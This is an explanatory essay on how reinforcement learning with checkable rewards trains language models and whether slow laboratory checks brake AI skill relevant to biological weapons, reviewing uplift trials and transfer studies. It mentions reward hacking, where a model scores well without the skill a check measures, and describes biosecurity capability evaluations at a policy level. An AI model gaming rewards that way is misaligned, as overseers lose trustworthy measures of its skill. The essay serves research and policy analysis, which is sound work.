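# The shift from spillover to purpose-built training in AI biology, and the wet-lab brake on biological weapons

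## How models learn from checkable answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become much better at biology in the past few years. Their developers aimed much of the training at mathematics and computer code, but some of the skill spilled over. Developers and AI-for-science companies are now writing training tasks for science itself, and some want robot-run laboratories to grade the answers. Both approaches matter for biosecurity because a common argument is that AI skill relevant to biological weapons will grow slowly as long as only slow, costly laboratory work can confirm answers in biology. These developments all rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that pass an automatic check more likely.

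### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open method for training language models, gave this technique its name. The older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

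*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a full training run. Each step began with 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 separate answers to each, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A verifier, which is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, then checked each answer. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with a stored one, and for programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. Finally, the training algorithm adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like the successful ones more probable.

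Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 15.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition on a single try at the start of training and 77.9% at the end, without human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. It also chose not to score reasoning tasks with neural networks because it had found that such scorers encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well without having the skill the check was meant to measure.

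Engineers package a training task as an environment, which specifies what the model sees, what it may do and how its answers are scored. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a generator of problem instances, a function that turns an instance into a question, and a reward function that scores any answer as 0 or 1. The reward function does not need to contain the answer. For example, a program can check a completed Sudoku grid using only the rules, so the same program works for any number of puzzles.

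### How a reward becomes an update

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the question may be one that the model always gets right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from DeepSeek, introduced a way round this in an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question and gives it an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

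Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all $G$ attempts in the group. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the two pushes up and six smaller pushes down sum to zero, apart from rounding.

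*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that for pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a pass reduces to the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A lone pass among eight gets $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. The rarest successes therefore get the largest weight, even though they may be luck. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that guesses blindly among four options will pass about twice in eight attempts, and those two lucky guesses get the same advantage as two answers that came from knowledge. Some recipes drop the division by the standard deviation. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which trains a model on questions drawn from the biological literature, drops it to avoid a bias tied to question difficulty. With two passes in eight, a pass would then count +0.75 and a failure −0.25.

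When all eight attempts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups also dilute the signal from the rest of the batch, because the update averages over all attempts, including theirs. In one setup, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of the batch came from such groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, offers the usual remedy of drawing more questions until the batch holds only groups with mixed results.

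That keeps the batch full, but the model still learns nothing from the hard question that dropped out. To learn from it, the model needs at least one success and one failure on that question. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. That is three attempts at a 50% success rate, about ten at 10%, and about a hundred at 1%. At zero, no number of attempts is enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the dead zone, and on its set of hard problems ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Its solution is to give the model the opening of a worked solution, which requires that someone already has one.

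*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that a higher share of all-fail problems goes with worse performance across training checkpoints, with a correlation of −0.86. This is only tentative evidence that all-fail problems impede learning, since a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness. The arithmetic of RLVR is stronger evidence. RLVR amplifies what a model already does occasionally, so a model that never proposes a workable experiment would gain nothing from a laboratory that tested its proposals, however accurate the tests.

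### When the check is wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these errors separately. If a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a right attempt earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the expected reward gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect check. If two of the eight attempts in the earlier example are right, an average of 1.6 right attempts and 1.2 wrong ones will pass, so about 43% of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. The model still learns, because a right attempt is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

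Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a check. Write $J$ for the gap (the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass) and $p$ for the probability that the model answers wrongly. In their simplest case, $p$ changes over time as

$$\dot{p} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ settles the direction. While the gap stays above zero, errors shrink, only more slowly: at $J = 0.5$ training needs roughly twice as many steps. As the gap nears zero, progress slows to a halt and the model drifts. Below zero, training makes wrong answers more likely until they take over, and extra computing power only gets it there sooner.

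To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and corrupted the test programs' verdicts by known amounts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first try.

| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
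| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reverses direction at the point the theory predicts. At the same gap of 0.3, a check that rejects good answers did less damage than one that accepts bad answers. It is still unclear whether the stronger claim holds, that a noisy check only slows learning and doesn't change the final skill, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind.

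Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong labels do much more harm than earlier studies suggested. Those studies had claimed good results from training data with only wrong labels, but Zhu and Kang found correct labels mixed in. After they cleaned the data, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. In a task that involved turning questions into database queries, ordinary human labelling mistakes reduced performance by 5–12%.

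The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random for each attempt, so right answers were still accepted more often than wrong ones on every question. When a stored answer is wrong, the checker rejects every right attempt at that question and accepts any attempt that repeats the mistake. The gap between the acceptance rates of right and wrong attempts is then zero or negative for that question, even if the average gap across the dataset is large. Researchers also disagree about remedies. Cai and colleagues report that correcting the rewards for estimated error rates improves training, while Zhu and Kang found that existing improvements to the algorithm did about as well as plain GRPO on bad data.

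### Four properties of a verifier

A verifier's usefulness for training depends on how noisy it is, how much it costs, how long it takes to return a result, and how closely it matches the skill the developer wants. Code tests and biology experiments differ on all four.

A code test costs next to nothing. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training software agents, priced the sandboxes (isolated computing spaces in which a model's code runs) for a 500-step run. Renting capacity for 252 of them for 70 hours would cost about $1,700, or just under ten cents per sandbox-hour. The team paid almost nothing because it used spare capacity on machines it had already rented. Code tests can also run in large numbers. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a system that supports over 10,000 sandboxes at once, and *Sandman* (2026) describes one that created millions of them in production training. By contrast, every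 attempt at a biology experiment uses up materials, instrument time and usually staff time. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, describes laboratory validation of biological predictions as slow and expensive, and "hard" verification as scarce for that reason.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs 16 tasks with eight attempts each, all 128 in parallel, and cuts off an agent's work after 300 seconds. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), checking takes up little of a trial on average, though some checks run long. Running attempts in parallel can shorten a step, but the steps still have to follow one another, because each batch of attempts should come from the model that the previous update produced. An experiment on living cells that returned its result in one day would be quick. At one step a day, a 500-step run would last sixteen months, and a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's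 would last 28 years. These figures illustrate the scale of the delay but are not forecasts, since a developer could take fewer and larger steps or let the updates lag behind the attempts.

Rad and colleagues point out that test suites for code miss edge cases and sometimes reject valid solutions. Still, the same program nearly always gets the same verdict twice. Repeating an experiment on living material may give a different result, because samples and batches vary and a handling error can make a sound design fail. Repetition reduces this noise when the errors are independent. For the 80%/20% check described earlier, a majority vote over three repeats would raise the gap from 0.6 to about 0.79, at three times the cost.

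An experiment may have the advantage on only one property, which is how close the scored task is to the real skill. Writing a short program that passes thorough hidden tests is more or less the skill itself, but larger software tasks leave room for cheating. In interviews about training environments, the research institute Epoch AI found that reward hacking was a top concern, and *LEGO-RL* restricts network access and hides a project's version history so that the agent cannot game the reward. In biology, questions with stored answers are easy to check but far from laboratory competence. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, current models do well on surface question-answering but struggle with deep reasoning about complex procedures. A physical experiment tests a proposal in the real world, but the instrument still measures a stand-in for the result that matters. If a technician or a robot does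 the bench work, the score tests the model's design but not its grasp of bench work.

One workaround in *Reasoning4Sciences* is a soft verifier, a predictive model or simulator that scores an answer in place of an experiment. In biology, this can be a virtual cell model. A soft verifier is nearly as fast and cheap to run as a code test, but it can be wrong, and it tends to repeat the same errors, as a faulty answer key would.

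### Two paths to better biology

A model can improve at biology in two ways. One is incidental transfer, or spillover, which comes from training on other subjects, chiefly mathematics and code. In a small example from outside biology, He and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic and algorithm puzzles, with no mathematics dataset, and its score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Transfer needs no biological verifier, so the cost and delay of experiments do not limit it. How much of it reaches biology, and which parts of biology, is an empirical question.

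The other path is to train models in dedicated science environments, which developers build to teach scientific skill. Most of these environments need no laboratory and take their reward from a stored answer (as in *BioAlchemy*), a program, another model or a soft verifier. Environments with a laboratory provide a laboratory reward, which is a score computed from a physical experiment and used to change the model's weights.

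That last definition excludes two approaches. *PertMind* (2026) computes its rewards from recorded measurements of how cells respond to interventions. The data came from a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments on biological or chemical samples), but the experiments were over before training began, so *PertMind* belongs with the environments that need no laboratory. Checking an answer takes only a lookup, but the checks can only cover questions that somebody has already measured. The definition also excludes closed-loop experimentation, in which a model uses fresh results to choose the next experiments, because the model's weights don't change.

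Actual training runs mix the two paths. The reasoning questions in *DeepSeek-R1* included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. About 6,750 of the science questions (30.7%) were in biology. These were dedicated science environments of the most basic kind, so the model's skill in biology cannot be credited to training on mathematics and code alone.

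## The argument that laboratory checks slow weapons-relevant AI training

RLVR works only where something can check the answer, so it ought to work badly where checking is hard. In biology the final check is usually an experiment. The wet-lab verification brake is the claimed slowing of weapons-relevant AI training for this reason, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. AI skill grows fastest where success is cheap to check.
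2. Success at weapons-relevant biology shows only in the laboratory.
3. Experiments of this kind are slow, costly and tightly controlled.
4. AI skill at weapons-relevant biology therefore lags behind skill at mathematics and code.

The last step follows from the others, but researchers can also test it directly.

People who talk about a laboratory "brake" may mean any of three things. A training brake slows a model's learning because every reward requires an experiment. A measurement brake slows the discovery of what a finished model can do because a realistic test requires people to do weeks of laboratory work. Bench difficulty is the trouble people have making experiments work, with or without AI. The argument above supports only a training brake. Bench difficulty could protect the public even if models had learned everything in the literature. A measurement brake protects nobody, since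 it delays the warning about a model's abilities without reducing them.

### Cheap checks and fast progress

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Experiments on living material are slower, noisier and harder to run in large numbers than code tests, but they may be better at ranking solutions because an instrument often returns a number.

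*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast for medical research. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, because scoring a candidate costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

Wei's law combines two claims. The first is that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, and his evidence is that AI has already solved most published benchmarks of this kind. The second, which the brake argument depends on, is that tasks that are hard to check are hard to train on. Wei remarks that hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular, so the benchmark record contains few of them and cannot show that AI will remain unable to learn hard-to-check skills. The way RLVR works does support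 the second claim, because a model learns less from sparse and noisy rewards, but only for training on the task itself.

A model can also gain biological skill incidentally, from training on other subjects, and if it gains enough this way, the cost of experiments hardly matters. A defender of the brake can answer that mathematics teaches a model to reason but not how living material behaves. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also points out that a language model cannot run experiments to create new empirical knowledge. These are good answers for facts that nobody has recorded, but for the rest, a model can combine better reasoning with what it has already read.

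### What only a laboratory can confirm

An experiment can fail even when its plan looks right. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a Hindustan Times news feature, says that working out why a delicate experiment went wrong and what to change in the next one is an essential skill that no textbook alone can teach.

But weapons-relevant biology involves several skills, and only bench work has to happen in a laboratory. Recall, data analysis and much design work happen on a computer. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key. In biology, developers can write answer keys from decades of finished experiments. For experiments that nobody has run, they can use a soft verifier.

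Models have already made some progress on the computational work. According to the blog post *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a study by Brady, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND showed that AI agents can design functional DNA sequences. In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biological tools. The agents managed the initial interactions, but Lee and colleagues call for separate tests of whether agents can design anything with such tools, so the result shows that agents can access the tools, not yet that they can use them skilfully. Neither study addresses how difficult the laboratory work is.

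Defenders of the wet-lab brake argument can reply that soft verifiers can be wrong and that answer keys cover only past experiments. This seems right, but it narrows the second step of the argument. Only bench work and designs that go beyond existing measurements require laboratory confirmation.

### Slow, costly and controlled

Few people would dispute that experiments are slow and costly, and they are also subject to controls. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a physical laboratory using only low-risk materials. The study still needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and an advisory board that included national security experts had to authorise publication. A company that wanted training rewards from dangerous experiments would face much stricter controls.

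The training might not need dangerous experiments, though. Hong and colleagues used harmless lab work as a model of hazardous work because the two share many basic skills. If evaluators can measure some of the relevant skill this way, a developer can presumably train some of it this way too, and most of the controls would not apply. The lab work would still cost money and take time, at least until automation reduces both.

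The strength of this objection depends on how well skill carries over from the harmless version of the work to the dangerous one, which nobody has measured. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that the tasks were simpler than some of the work they stood in for. The trial also left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. A model trained on similar tasks would have the same gaps in its training.

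### Whether the skill lags

Models already do well on written tests of laboratory biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of this test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Much of this knowledge probably comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes scientific papers. Pretraining requires no experiments, so slow laboratory checks do not limit what a model learns at this stage. A lag behind mathematics is also little reassurance by itself, because a model could be far worse at biology than at mathematics and still know more virology than most virologists.

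There is better evidence that AI agents lag in experimental judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent is given the records the laboratory had when it faced a decision, and must commit to a next step. Its score is the share it meets of 20 to 22 yes/no criteria, all tied to what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

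These scores may understate what the agents can do. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowered the scores. Each agent made only one attempt per task, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the best one. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. The low scores support the fourth step of the argument, but the method used to produce them undercuts the second. Reilly and colleagues graded a hard laboratory skill without running a new experiment, and a developer could use recorded decisions in the same way to train a model.

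### A trial at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the most informative study of how hard laboratory work is. They wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five basic laboratory tasks without a protocol or human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for a longer virology workflow. The AI group used models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

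Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five people without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI being anything from a large handicap to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

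Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect (1.0). The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

Measures of partial progress also favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, with the widest gap in cell culture (69% against 55%), where its members also succeeded about six days sooner. More of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But people who used the models more did not do better, which is odd if the models caused the difference. Active Site treats the result as fairly good evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence for a modest one, which seems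 fair.

Forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, and especially how much AI would help them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts for the core tasks as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

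None of this evidence shows whether a training brake exists. The trial measured how much one generation of models helped beginners. It could not show why those models weren't more useful or how fast later ones would improve.

### Bad advice or untrained hands

One explanation for the low completion rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and that reading cannot replace it. If so, a model that learns from text can give beginners only limited help, however good it becomes. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view.

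Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers very different things, from manual routines that people pick up with practice to expert judgment that takes years. The trial offers some support for their objection, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because of the tacit knowledge it requires.

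*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, suggests that both sides were partly arguing about the wrong thing. One core task began with a choice of materials, which participants could work out entirely on a computer. In the original coding, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the obstacle appeared to be a lack of hands-on laboratory skill.

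But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their final attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, which leaves 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. The true success rate for the hands-on work may be lower than 41%, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Still, many people failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice.

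A computer can check whether a model chose the right materials, so slow laboratories do not delay training on that task. Part of what looked like the difficulty of laboratory work was a weakness in the models, of a kind that RLVR can repair. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, although better advice does not necessarily produce better results at the bench.

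### Much the same models, without the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied beginners using models from roughly the same period, but entirely on computers. They worked through eight sets of biosecurity tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three. The models often did even better alone, which means that in those cases the beginners weren't using them as well as they could have.

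The study is less solid than the size of the effect suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order, and another 47 with scientific training and programming experience typically did one long task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the beginners had ample time, so the comparison with experts unduly favors the beginners. The beginners' accuracy was also low to start with. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives it as 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4, so they may be rough, but they show that most answers can still be wrong after a fourfold gain.

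The 4.16 figure measures accuracy on questions and the 1.42 figure measures completion of physical tasks, so comparing them does not establish that the laboratory absorbs most of the benefit of AI. The gap does fit the idea that the difficulty of bench work protects against beginners even when a model has the knowledge. But the computer study is evidence against a brake on training. By mid-2025 models had reached expert level on many written biology problems, which they could hardly have done if progress on such problems had to wait for experiments.

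### The cost of finding out

The measurement brake is the easiest of the three to document. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so the results of such a trial will always apply to an earlier generation of models. METR proposes running one about twice a year to check the quicker written tests. It sees the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can run a trial well, rather than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million.

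When models scored below experts on written tests, a company could use the scores to help rule out serious danger, even without trials. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores can no longer help rule out danger. Hong and colleagues' results show that high scores do not establish danger either.

Developers have had to make safety judgments with limited evidence. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that internal trials with novices contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Earlier uplift studies left considerable doubt because they had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. The developers' judgments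 reflected the limits of this evidence as much as the models' abilities, and a large laboratory trial might have either increased or reduced their concern.

More recent statements are less tentative about what the models can do. In an August 2026 disclosure quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic said its model Claude Fable 5 could "outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" and give operational support on others. This claim is about the model's skill, not what a beginner could do with it. No published bench trial appears to have tested how much 2026 models help beginners.

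## What biology gains from training on mathematics and code

By mid-2025, models had become good at written biology without new experiments. Some of this ability came from biology text in pretraining, and some may have been incidental transfer from training on other subjects. To test for transfer, researchers can measure a model's biology score before and after training it on data that contains no biology. The change in score, which can be negative, is the transfer. A model that is good at both mathematics and biology is not evidence of transfer, since its developer may have trained it on both.

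### Three ways transfer could work

The simplest possibility is elicitation, in which training draws out knowledge the model already has. A model may have learned a fact in pretraining and still fail to produce it because it answers too quickly. Practice on mathematics teaches it to work longer on a question, so it recalls the fact more often. If elicitation is the only effect, the gains are limited to what the model learned in pretraining.

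Training may also teach general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each result. These habits should help with any question that takes several steps, as long as the model knows enough to carry out each one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted a model's mistakes on a mathematics test before and after four training runs. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while right answers in the wrong format were already rare before training (1.8%). *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), which trained models on artificial tasks and tested them on mathematics, suggests that a preference for well-structured reasoning carries over to a new field, but that models still need training in that field to carry out the steps.

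The last possibility is tool use, since a model that has learned to write and run programs while solving mathematics problems can do the same with biological data. These gains should appear only on questions that a calculation can settle.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of how training on one subject can help or harm another. They split an answer into a choice of strategy and the execution of that strategy. In their simplified model, training on one subject changes only the choice of strategy in another. For a single training question and two strategies, $A$ and $B$, their result reduces to

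$$\frac{\pi_1(A \mid x')}{\pi_1(B \mid x')} = \frac{\pi_0(A \mid x')}{\pi_0(B \mid x')} \times k^{c}$$

Here $x'$ is a new question, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the probabilities of choosing a strategy before and after training. Training multiplied the odds of $A$ on the training question by $k$, and $c$ measures how similar the two questions look to the model.

Training on mathematics can help a model with one biology question and hurt it on another. Suppose the training multiplies the odds that the model calculates an answer, rather than comparing known cases, by nine. On a biology question with a similarity of 0.5 to mathematics, those odds triple, so a model that used to calculate a quarter of the time now does so half the time. Its chance of choosing the right approach rises from 25% to 50% if that approach is calculation, but falls from 75% to 50% if it is comparing cases.

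To see whether real models behave this way, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if training concentrates on favored strategies. But 12.7% of the later answers used an approach absent from the earlier 16. Some may have been new to the model, or they may just have been too rare to appear in the first 16 answers.

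### The GURU experiment

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how training a model on one subject affects its performance on others in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 questions with checkable answers in six domains. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. These were base models, which had been through pretraining only.

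Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from other domains. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables only when they trained on examples of those tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so there was more for later training to draw out. They did not measure that coverage, but the pattern across difficulty levels fits their explanation. Training on other domains readily raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests, raised them much less on harder ones, and barely raised them on the hardest tasks in the set.

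GURU provides little evidence about research biology because its science questions are general ones collected from the web. A 1.5-billion-parameter model judges whether each answer agrees with a reference answer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues considered this verifier noisy, so they filtered the questions more strictly and kept only about 3,600 of 232,000.

They also trained models of both sizes on the full collection and compared them with models trained chiefly on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.8%, against 37.6% for the mathematics-focused Open-Reasoner-Zero. At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher, with 55.7% against 50.6%. The training runs differed in more than subject matter, so this is weak evidence, but a model can evidently do well on a science exam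 without many science questions in its reinforcement learning.

### Why later results disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most models' gains did not carry over to other subjects. This happened mainly in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. In a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen3-14B base model on mathematics problems by imitation and another by reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the model's GPQA score from 42.6% to 55.9% but lowered its score on a healthcare exam from 37.6% to 34.8%. Reinforcement learning raised both scores, to 57.7% and 40.2%.

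Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. Their reinforcement-learning model scores 79.6% on this index, but only about 15% when one planning test, on which the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, is left out. The low starting score may be an artefact, since Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% on the same test.

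Newer experiments with GPQA have produced very different results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on a version of the same mathematics data. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 5,000 questions from one subject at a time.

| Experiment | Starting model | Trained on | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 42.6% | 57.7% |
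| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics and code | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Mathematics | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 10.7% | 19.6% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Science | 9.6% | 36.9% |

The first two rows show results from training the same model with the same algorithm, but one gain is three times the other. Huan and colleagues' model also finished with a much better score on competition mathematics (55.7% against 33.1%), so it may simply have learned more. Gemma, a Google model, got worse at science when trained on the same data that improved Qwen. It had already learned to follow instructions and gained only two points on a standard mathematics test, but these facts might explain only a small benefit, not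 a loss. Under the strategy account, a loss is possible when training favors strategies that suit a model's mathematics better than its science.

Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so Qwen3-4B, at 10%, must often have failed to give an answer the scorer could read. It was still below chance after mathematics training, so the nine-point gain could have come entirely from giving more readable answers. The science questions were multiple-choice, so part of the 27-point gain may also come from learning the format, but not all of it, because the final score is well above chance.

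Test scores can also understate a model's skill because of how its answers are formatted. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on code, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, partly because it wrote answers in forms that the scorer could not extract. The score of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from 69% to 72% after the same training on code.

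Mathematics training barely changes scores on tests of recall. HEAD-QA, the healthcare exam in Huan and colleagues' comparison, covers pharmacology, chemistry, nursing, psychology, biology and medicine, according to *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026). In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training raised Qwen's score on it from 36.1% to 37.0% and lowered Gemma's from 39.2% to 38.7%. They counted the option the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, which left no room for written reasoning. One would expect changes this small if mathematics training improves a model's use of knowledge without adding any.

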